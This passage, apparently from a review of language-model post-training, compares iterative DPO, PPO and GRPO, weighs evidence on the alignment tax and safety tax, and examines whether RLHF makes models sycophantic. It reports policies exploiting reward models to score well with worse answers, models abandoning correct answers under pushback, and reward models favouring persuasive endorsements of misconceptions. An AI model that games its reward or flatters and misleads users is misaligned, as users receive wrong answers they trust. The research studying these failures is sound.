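|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |

Iterative DPO scored 7 to 9 points higher than offline DPO, which had already added 12 to 17. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fresh answers, because the recipe also selects pairs with a large difference in quality and uses a reward model trained on a broad collection of preference data. The absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. The same iterative model scored 37.2 instead of 31.3 under a different configuration of AlpacaEval 2.

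Dong and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 as another project that improved through rounds of new human feedback, but note that its data and training details, like Anthropic's, are not fully public. Anthropic's use of new human labels therefore has no open replication.

More samples scored by the same reward system don't always help. Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) trained models of about 25B and 150B parameters with PPO in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding five million new prompts to their original one million did not improve performance. The reward model rated the policy's answers above the reference answers on about 90% of the new prompts, but when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and scored well only by exploiting the reward model.

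Shen and colleagues got better results by keeping only the lowest-scoring 10% of new prompts and by training on code and mathematics first. Together, these changes raised the overall score on one of their test sets by 1.1 points. They also say that iterated RLHF can reduce reward hacking but makes the policy's answers less varied, which limits further progress. Anthropic had worried about the same loss of variety in 2022.

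### Whether PPO was essential

Five of the six early OpenAI and Anthropic papers used reinforcement learning, and all five used PPO. The companies also used it for ChatGPT and Claude, which made it easy to credit PPO itself for the chatbots' success. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, made the strongest case for it. They compared the methods on Llama 2 7B for dialogue and safety, and on Code Llama 34B for programming:

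| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dialogues, reward from a separate model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety data, share of safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data, relative helpfulness | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory programming problems (APPS) | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

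On Anthropic's dialogues, iterative DPO closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 judged PPO's answer better in 36% of comparisons, iterative DPO's better in 28%, and the rest ties. Fresh answers therefore account for much of PPO's advantage over DPO on these dialogues. On the safety data, iterative DPO was as safe as PPO but much less helpful.

PPO's lead was largest in programming, but those results are weak evidence about human preferences because test cases decided which programs were correct. The results also depended on model size. The 7B version of Code Llama solved 29.4% of the introductory problems after PPO, slightly fewer than the 30.0% it solved after SFT alone.

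PPO also needed careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it lowered the 34B model's score on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Rescaling the training signal within each batch brought the score back to 38.1%, larger batches raised it to 42.3%, and gradually updating the reference model used for the KL penalty raised it to 44.4%. Together these changes added 26 points, compared with PPO's final 10-point lead over iterative DPO, so a team that finds PPO worse than DPO may have used poor settings.

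*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) tested how much the algorithm matters relative to other choices. With the same starting models and preference data, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points across five datasets. Better preference data improved some abilities by up to 8 points. An average and a maximum aren't directly comparable, but the researchers also ranked data first in importance, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts used for PPO. The best preference data was synthetic, and DPO trained on it as a fixed dataset, so "better data" here doesn't mean fresh data from the current policy.

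PPO showed no advantage in the Allen Institute's next experiments. In an early test described in *Tulu 3*, the fine-tuned model averaged 55.7 before preference training. PPO scored 54.5 and 55.5 with two different settings, and ordinary DPO scored 55.2. A version of DPO that adjusts for answer length scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on its settings, a much wider range than the gap between PPO and ordinary DPO. In a later, more controlled comparison, PPO scored about the same as DPO or slightly lower. PPO took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. The team had not tuned the reward model and thought more work might improve PPO, but chose DPO for learning from preferences because it needed less compute.

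The team kept PPO for tasks where a program can check the answer, then replaced it there too. PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and the team had been initializing that network from a reward model. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 32B model in the OLMo 2 family used GRPO instead, which removed the need for a reward model at that stage. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a similar sequence for the next generation, with SFT followed by DPO and then reinforcement learning based on GRPO. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than directly after SFT, so it and DPO can complement each other.

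These projects show that a modern post-training recipe can work without PPO, but not that it can work without fresh answers, because GRPO, like PPO, trains on answers the policy generates during training.

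## Whether alignment training costs or adds capability

RLHF rewards a model for answers that people like, which might make the model worse at tasks such as translation or arithmetic. Researchers call such a loss an alignment tax, and a gain on such tasks an alignment bonus. OpenAI found a tax when it trained InstructGPT, along with a way to reduce it. Anthropic reported a tax for small models but a bonus for large ones.

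Both findings hold in a narrower form. Open experiments show losses on the kinds of tests where OpenAI saw them, and also show models becoming more capable than their base models. But in the closest open counterpart to Anthropic's experiment, nearly all of the gain in knowledge, reasoning and coding came from supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences.

### OpenAI's losses and the pretraining mix

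OpenAI tested its models on public benchmarks both zero-shot, without any solved examples, and few-shot, with some solved examples before the question. PPO on its own lowered many of the scores. OpenAI then added a second term to the training objective:

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ · E[ log π(z) ]

The first part is the usual reward with its KL penalty. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the objective also rewards the policy for predicting ordinary text. OpenAI set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining passages for every answer the policy generated, which doubled the training time. OpenAI gave the name InstructGPT to the models trained with this mix.

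The table gives zero-shot scores for the 175B models. The SFT model had more fine-tuning than the model PPO started from, so its scores are only a rough guide to performance before PPO.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading and reasoning (DROP) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Questions in a conversation (QuAC) | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
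| French to English | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Most sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| What a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 74.0 | 65.4 | 68.3 | 73.1 |
| Whether a passage implies a claim (RTE) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
| Positive or negative sentiment (SST) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |

The pretraining mix recovered 16 of the 21 points lost under PPO on SQuAD, but only 2 of the 14 lost on DROP. Scores recovered more fully when the prompt included solved examples. The SQuAD score then fell from 69.8 to 52.0 under PPO and returned to 69.9 with the mix.

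A stronger KL penalty was a poor substitute for mixing in pretraining passages. When OpenAI raised the penalty coefficient to 100 times its default on the 1.3B model, the reward dropped sharply, and scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty acts only on answers to the training prompts, whereas the pretraining passages cover a much wider range of text.

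Some of the lost points may reflect style rather than ability. SQuAD, DROP and QuAC use the F1 score, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the expected one. For example, the expected answer to a DROP question about which age group was the second largest is "25 to 44". A model that writes "People aged 25 to 44 were second" is right, but only three of its seven words match, so its F1 score is 0.6 instead of 1. A wordier model would lose points this way repeatedly. But few-shot prompts include solved examples that show how short an answer should be, and few-shot SQuAD scores still fell 18 points after PPO, so either the model did not follow the examples or the drop reflects more than wordiness.

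Large models lost points too. On SQuAD, PPO lowered the score of the 1.3B model by 7 points, the 6B model by 11 and the 175B model by 21. On DROP the losses were 3, 8 and 14. The largest model also lost the most on QuAC and translation. OpenAI had tried only two learning rates at 175B, so poor tuning might explain part of that model's larger losses, but these scores show no sign that larger models lose less.

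### Anthropic's bonus

Bai and colleagues reported nearly the opposite trend. They averaged scores on seven tests: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science questions), OpenBookQA (more science questions), HellaSwag, Lambada (guessing the last word of a passage) and TriviaQA. RLHF lowered the average for small models, but for the 13B and 52B models it raised the zero-shot average and left the few-shot average about the same. TriviaQA was the only test on which the large models did not improve.

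Bai and colleagues write in their summary of contributions that alignment has "essentially no cost to performance", but this holds only for their two largest models. They think the difference between small and large models is partly because larger models forget less during fine-tuning. In a footnote, they add that safety researchers who work only with small models could reach wrong conclusions about large ones.

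The baseline was a plain language model, but the RLHF policies started from context-distilled models. Distillation had already trained those models on 350 million tokens, about half of them from Stack Exchange questions and top-rated answers formatted as conversations with an assistant. The comparison therefore measures the combined effect of distillation and RLHF. It doesn't include scores for the distilled models alone, so RLHF's share of the effect is unknown.

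A plain model can also fail a zero-shot test of material it has learned. Suppose it can answer 60% of a set of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, for a score of 70%. If it fails to treat a fifth of the prompts as multiple-choice questions and answers those at random, its score drops to 61%. Any training that teaches it to treat the prompt as a question will restore the 9 points without adding knowledge. Solved examples in the prompt have the same effect, so a bonus of this kind should vanish in few-shot tests, as Anthropic's did.

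The question format probably exaggerated the contrast between sizes. The prompts for MMLU, ARC and OpenBookQA listed the options before asking for an answer. Bai and colleagues found that this layout raises the scores of large models and lowers those of small ones, which makes ability seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. But the format can't explain the whole contrast, because the large models also improved on HellaSwag and Lambada, whose prompts list no options.

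Bai and colleagues suggest in a footnote that small models may also have lost capability partly because the feedback data consisted almost entirely of judgments of text from 52B-parameter models.

HellaSwag is the only one of these general ability tests that both companies used. OpenAI's 175B model lost 4 points on it under PPO, but gained 3 over GPT-3 with pretraining data mixed in. Anthropic's much smaller 52B model gained without it, so parameter count doesn't explain the difference.

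### Programming after RLHF

Anthropic also applied RLHF to models that it had first fine-tuned on Python code. The feedback contained hardly any programming. On HumanEval, where a model completes a function and a program runs tests on the result, RLHF again hurt small models and helped large ones. (The 3B model is missing because its training was unstable.)

For the 52B model, Bai and colleagues measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, so it could easily raise the score at k = 1 but lower it at k = 100. To compare the models fairly, they tried ten combinations of sampling settings and used the best one for each model at each k. The RLHF model scored higher at every k up to 100.

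The advantage was modest, though. Bai and colleagues found that the original code model did slightly better than the RLHF model, across many values of k, when its prompt described a helpful assistant and included a couple of coding examples. The prompt ended with the assistant saying that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Evidently the original model could already write the better programs, and both the prompt and the training made it do so more often. In another test, they put buggy code in the prompt, which usually makes a model's own code worse. The RLHF models did no better on this test than the models they had started from.

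On answers from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, the RLHF models predicted the text less well than the code models did, but they were better at telling popular answers from unpopular ones, judging by the gap between the probabilities they gave to each kind.

### Forgetting in an open 3B model

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), Lin, Lin and colleagues tested for the tax in OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT conversations and then trained it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Their main method was a form of repeated best-of-n, in which the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, trained on the highest-scoring answer to each, and then repeated the process.

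As the reward rose, scores on reading comprehension (versions of SQuAD and DROP) and French-to-English translation fell steadily, while scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. OpenAI had found losses on the same reading and translation tasks, using a different model and training algorithm. Lin and colleagues measured losses relative to the instruction-tuned model, whereas OpenAI had compared its models with untuned GPT-3. The experiment by Lin and colleagues is therefore the better evidence that training on preferences causes forgetting by itself.

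They also compared ways of limiting the damage. Stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and strengthening the KL penalty all protected the test scores, but at the cost of reward. The best compromise was usually the simplest method, averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF:

θ_average = (1 − α)·θ_before + α·θ_after

OpenAI's remedy, mixing in pretraining data, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much pretraining text as alignment text. Lin and colleagues suspect that a small sample of a huge pretraining set doesn't cover many of the abilities worth preserving.

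The alignment tax can be reduced without lowering reward. When Lin and colleagues averaged only the layers nearest the input, reward and test scores both improved. They then averaged different layers in different proportions and applied this to Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) reports that merging weights throughout training works better than merging them once at the end.

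### Scores after each stage of open models

Open releases now include the model after each training stage, so researchers can see where capability is gained or lost. The most useful comparison for Anthropic's claim comes from *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which starts from Llama 2 13B, the same size as the smaller of the two Anthropic models that gained capability from alignment training. The paper applies SFT, then PPO with different preference datasets, including Anthropic's own and UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that rates different qualities of an answer separately.

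| Skill | Llama 2 base | After SFT | PPO, Anthropic's data | PPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 52.0 | 55.4 | 54.9 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 48.6 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 58.0 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| Following instructions | not reported | 44.2 | 47.0 | 54.4 |

Compared with the base model, the baseline in Anthropic's paper, a model trained with PPO on Anthropic's data gains 3 points on MMLU, 12 on reasoning and 15 on coding. Compared with the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, it loses half a point on MMLU and gains less than a point on each of the other two. Anthropic skipped SFT, so its own gains can't have come from that stage, but the comparison shows how much improvement from earlier training can be wrongly credited to RLHF when the baseline is the base model.

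The choice of preference data affected some skills far more than others. In 14 DPO runs on different datasets, MMLU scores stayed between 54.7 and 55.7, so preference training had little effect on the model's factual knowledge. Coding scores ranged from 37.7 to 46.6, compared with 45.1 before DPO. The lowest coding score came from training on Chatbot Arena votes from 2024, which also cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1.

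*Olmo 3* gives scores for a newer model family trained in more stages. The next table shows scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning for two 32B models, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first.

| Type of task | Direct model: SFT → DPO → RL | Reasoning model: SFT → DPO → RL |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 78.1 |
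| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.3 |
| Exam knowledge (MMLU) | 79.0 → 81.9 → 80.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 → 86.4 |
| Recall of facts (PopQA) | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 30.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFBench) | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 68.1 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 69.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 83.6 |

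Mathematics and programming scores improved at every stage in both models. Factual recall rose with DPO, then fell with reinforcement learning by 3.5 points in one model and 6.1 in the other. The 7B direct model showed the same rise and fall. Repeated runs of the recall test typically differ by less than 0.2 points, so these changes aren't noise. Chat scores also rose with DPO, then lost part or all of that gain with reinforcement learning.

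These results describe current alignment training but are little evidence about human feedback itself, because the DPO pairs combined a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's, and most of the reinforcement learning used answers that a program could check, with an AI judge for chat. The choice of training tasks also mattered. When the Olmo team applied reinforcement learning only to following precise instructions, chat scores fell as instruction scores rose. Training on a mixture of tasks preserved both.

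The 32B base model scored 76.2 on MMLU, below every figure in that row of the table, but the Olmo team tested base models with a separate suite, so the scores may not be directly comparable. Base models are also no longer the untouched baseline they were in 2022, because the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of pretraining. Training other than alignment can also cause forgetting. A stage that taught the 32B base model to handle long documents lowered its average mathematics score from 69.7 to 61.4.

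### The safety tax on reasoning models

Since 2025 much of the debate has moved to models that reason at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that training a model to reason made it better at hard problems but less safe. Later safety training restored its safety and took away some of its reasoning ability. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the experiment used two safety datasets, and the one that made the model safer also reduced its reasoning ability more.

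The evidence doesn't support the word "inevitably" in that survey's definition of the safety tax, which says that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes studies in which the loss depended on how researchers did the safety training. For instance, shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off between safety and performance, and another method freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning.

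The Olmo reasoning model is a partial counterexample. Its developers first released it after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training to 2,300 steps. Over the extra steps, its safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6 and its AIME 2025 score from 72.5 to 78.1. Safety and reasoning can therefore improve together, though this training focused mainly on reasoning and instructions, so it doesn't prove that dedicated safety training leaves reasoning unharmed. One plausible reading is that reasoning suffers when the last stage of training contains only safety examples.

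*SAVeR²* (2026) measures the tax by comparing reasoning scores just before and just after safety training, and counts a tax only if the scores fall. Its training method starts with a short round of fine-tuning on safety reasoning, picks training problems of moderate difficulty, and finishes with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify.

This baseline is stricter than the one Anthropic used in 2022. Suppose reasoning training raises a model's score on some test from 30 to 70, and safety training then lowers it to 62. *SAVeR²* would count a tax of 8 points. A comparison with the original model, like Anthropic's, would show a bonus of 32 points.

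### Whether many attempts solve more problems

A model's average score can rise even if it hasn't learned to solve any new problems. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any given try. Within 100 tries, it would solve about 99% of them. After training, the model solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and the other 40 never. Its first-try score has risen from 5% to 54%, but more tries can't get it past 60 problems. A user who wants one good answer would prefer the trained model, while a researcher who can check thousands of answers might prefer the base model.

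*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used pass@k to look for this effect in models trained on mathematics and code. The paper argues that if reinforcement learning extends what a model can do, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve in many attempts. It found that the base models already produced correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts. The test is only meaningful at practical values of k like these, because even random typing would succeed with enough attempts.

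In other experiments, gains lasted beyond the first attempt. In *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), three models of 7B to 9B parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions up to 16 attempts, while a 1.5B model's lead shrank. The Olmo team found that its DPO model solved more AIME problems than its SFT model at every number of attempts up to 32, even though the DPO model's answers were less varied. Neither result contradicts the earlier paper, because a lead at 16 or 32 attempts may disappear by 1,000.

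*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) is a more direct reply, because it explains why ordinary training might not reach new problems. Methods such as GRPO learn from differences in reward among several answers to the same problem. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand tries and writes eight answers, all eight will be wrong more than 99% of the time, leaving no difference to learn from. The paper's method finds problems the model almost never solves and adds a little guidance from a teacher on a few of them. Some answers then succeed, so the rewards differ and the model can learn from them. This raised pass@256 more consistently than the ordinary method did. However, the new reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have discovered it alone.

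RLHF improved Anthropic's code models at every k up to 100, which seems to fit the optimistic results, but a prompt helped at least as much without changing the weights. A higher score at k = 100 is therefore weak evidence of new ability unless the base model also had a good prompt. Anthropic's reward came from preferences about conversation, while the later experiments rewarded correct solutions, so the two kinds of training could easily affect the range of solvable problems differently.

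### Why one overall figure is ill-defined

Researchers still want a single number for the tax. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines forgetting as

F = C(reference model) − C(trained model)

where C is the average score over a chosen set of benchmarks. The definition is clear, but someone has to choose the reference and the benchmarks, and those choices can decide the sign of F.

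In OpenAI's 175B results, PPO without the pretraining mix lowered the average score on the eight zero-shot tests in the first table by 6.4 points. The average fell by 14.5 points on the four tests that require a written answer but rose by 1.7 on the four with fixed options. That rise came entirely from a 14-point gain on RTE, a test with only 277 questions. Most of Anthropic's tests also had fixed options, and the exception to its gains was TriviaQA, which asks for a free answer. Lambada asks for a missing word and improved, so the rule isn't perfect. Part of the disagreement between the two companies may therefore come from the tests they picked.

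The baseline probably accounts for much of Anthropic's bonus, since a plain language model is easy to beat when a test gives it no examples. Differences in data explain why two runs of the same algorithm on the same model can move coding or safety in opposite directions. The evidence that model size explains the results is weaker. OpenAI's losses grew with size while Anthropic's shrank, and the 7B direct Olmo model gained 2 points on MMLU and 14 on mathematics problems from DPO, although it is smaller than either model in which Anthropic saw a bonus. No open project described here has repeated Anthropic's comparison across a full range of sizes, with feedback on each model's own answers, so Anthropic's claim that the tax turns into a bonus as models grow remains untested.

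## Whether RLHF makes models flatter or mislead people

People tend to like answers that agree with them, so a model trained on their preferences might learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. The model might also learn to make its own wrong answers more convincing.

Anthropic reported in 2022 that sycophancy rises steeply with model size, with or without RLHF. OpenAI's base models did not show this trend, and nobody has explained the difference. In recent open models, much of the sycophancy appears before any preference training. Preference training then increases it in some models and reduces it in others. The best-known experiment in which RLHF taught a model to mislead people has held up less well. In the one setting that others reran, accuracy rose sharply when they gave a newer model the full text that the questions were about.

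### Repeating a user's opinion

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models repeat a user's opinion back to them. In one item, a user named Alice, a language-processing researcher from California, rejects the claim that most recent research on open-ended text generation is on the wrong track, then asks whether the model agrees with the claim. If the model also rejects it, the answer counts as sycophantic. Other items cover philosophy and politics. A model that sides with users as often as against them scores 50%.

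Larger models agreed with users much more often, but the amount of RLHF made little difference. Large models with no RLHF agreed about as often as fully trained ones. Perez and colleagues thought the agreement might come from the internet text used in pretraining, which contains many conversations between people with similar views.

A researcher who writes as nostalgebraist found the result startling, because a base model has little reason to assume that an unknown assistant shares the user's opinion. Nostalgebraist tried the language-processing items on OpenAI's models, using a few hundred items per model:

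| OpenAI model | Training | Agreed with the user |
|---|---|---|
| curie | Base model, smaller | 48% |
| davinci | Base model, larger | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | Base model, later generation | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | SFT | 53% |
| text-davinci-001 | Imitation of demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 60% |
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation of demonstrations and highly rated outputs | 95% |
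| text-davinci-003 | PPO | 93% |

People kept citing Anthropic's result despite informal evidence against it, so nostalgebraist repeated the analysis more carefully in 2023. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and the newer base model davinci-002 did so 53.5% of the time. Size again made little difference. An OpenAI researcher ran the test on the base version of GPT-4 and got 56.7%.

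Training after pretraining clearly affected how sycophantic OpenAI's models were, but reinforcement learning doesn't explain the differences between them. Text-davinci-002 was trained without reinforcement learning and was as sycophantic as text-davinci-003. Text-davinci-001 had the same kind of training as text-davinci-002 but was far less sycophantic. Nostalgebraist suspected that OpenAI had used different feedback data for the later models.

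### Why the two sets of results might differ

Perez suggested that the choice of statistic might explain the disagreement, but when nostalgebraist recalculated the results with Anthropic's statistic, they hardly changed. Anthropic had measured the share of items on which a model gave the agreeing answer the higher probability, while nostalgebraist had averaged that answer's probability across items. A model that gives the agreeing answer a 55% probability on every item therefore scores 100% by Anthropic's method and 55% by nostalgebraist's.

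Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompts ended with the assistant starting to say which answer it believed was best, and nostalgebraist's did not. Adding those words raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%, so the missing words don't explain the difference either.

Others wondered whether Anthropic's model with zero RLHF steps was really a base model. Bai and colleagues had started RLHF from models that had undergone context distillation, which trained them to respond as if they had been given a prompt about a polite, helpful assistant. This could easily have made them agreeable. Perez replied that the sycophancy paper had not used context distillation.

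After these checks, the most likely source of the difference is the models themselves, especially their pretraining data, but outsiders cannot test this on Anthropic's closed models. Whether sycophancy rises with size therefore depends on the model family. The pattern does not seem unique to Anthropic's models, because Wei and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in base versions of Google's PaLM with 62B or more parameters, and it grew with scale. Unlike Perez and colleagues, they also found that further training, in their case on instructions, increased sycophancy.

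### What human preferences reward

RLHF can make models sycophantic only if the preference data or the reward model favors agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a preference in Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from these features. It was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as Anthropic's 52B reward model.

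Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since any single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points, with everything else equal. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

Optimizing against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, the chosen answers were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise arguments that users said they liked. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

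A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. The Claude 2 reward model scored a persuasive endorsement of the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsements, because the corrections gave no details and each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a similar reward model. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

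Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often the right response. They used an AI grader to score replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. They ran the grader on Anthropic's data, votes from Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries.

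| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Equal | Preferred reply agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

People somewhat more often preferred the more agreeable reply. In Anthropic's data, the margin was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid moral claims. More worryingly, Chatbot Arena voters favored agreement with invalid moral claims by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favored disagreement. The earlier study controlled for other differences between replies, but these margins don't. They suggest that the bias toward flattery in human feedback depends on who gives the feedback and what they are judging.

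AI judges can also introduce the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model on rubrics that emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played down those values.

### When optimization amplifies agreement

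Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a biased reward model makes a policy more sycophantic. Suppose a user says something false, and the starting model agrees in a share p of its answers. If training reaches the ideal policy for a KL penalty of strength β, that share becomes

p′ = p·m₁ / ( p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀ )

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. Agreement therefore increases exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

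For example, if every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction and β = 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 40% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree less than 3% of the time. The same reward model can therefore increase agreement far more in a policy that is already unsure of its answers.

A reward model can also favor corrections on average and still make a policy more sycophantic. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and 1% score 6. With a penalty strength of β = 2, training makes agreement less common. With β = 1, the weaker penalty gives the few high-scoring answers so much weight that agreement becomes more common. This is a form of overoptimization, and it could help explain why researchers get mixed results from the same reward model.

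Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated and scored 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n made answers more sycophantic as n increased, and on the others it made them less so. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than its supervised fine-tuned counterpart.

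These results support the mechanism, but the proportion of biased prompts is less certain. The researchers instructed a model to agree or disagree, and its answers may differ from those a policy would write without that instruction. The results also imply that the overall effect of RLHF depends on the mix of prompts, since the reward favored correction on most of them.

### Where sycophancy appears during training

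In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) used open models' checkpoints to look for the training stage at which sycophancy begins. They tested 13 models with 7B or 8B parameters from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral lines on four sets of multiple-choice questions, and measured the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

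They argue that part of the disagreement in earlier work comes from counting changed answers. Whether an answer changes depends on both how strongly a suggestion moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer. They define the lead as

lead = log p(own answer) − log p(suggested answer)

and the push as the amount by which a suggestion reduces it. The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a suggestion pushes it by 2, so it switches. If training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 3, the model keeps its answer even though the suggestion now moves it more. In the tested models, training after pretraining made the typical lead between 2 and 20 times as large.

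Base models already responded to a suggestion when it came before the question. They also gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong, and later training mostly preserved such rankings of sources. But just mentioning that B was one of the options produced at least half the effect of a professor saying that B was the answer, so much of the effect was not deference.

Base models behaved differently when the objection came after they had answered. The researchers grouped each model's correct answers into fifths by the size of the lead, then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models they could test abandoned at most 20% of answers in almost every group. The released models abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Tulu 3 abandoned the most answers after SFT and fewer after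 DPO, while OLMo 2 abandoned more after every training stage.

Yao and colleagues conclude that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining and to give in to an objection during later training. This helps reconcile studies that used different tests, but it cannot explain why Perez and nostalgebraist disagreed, because they asked the same kind of question about different models.

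Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three broader tests on three open model lines. The first challenged correct answers to mathematics and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals. The second used the Anthropic items on politics, philosophy and language processing. The third measured social sycophancy, which means validating a user who asks for personal advice, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers. Preference training means DPO for OLMo 3 and Tulu 3, and a related method for SmolLM3.

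| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tulu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Repeating opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
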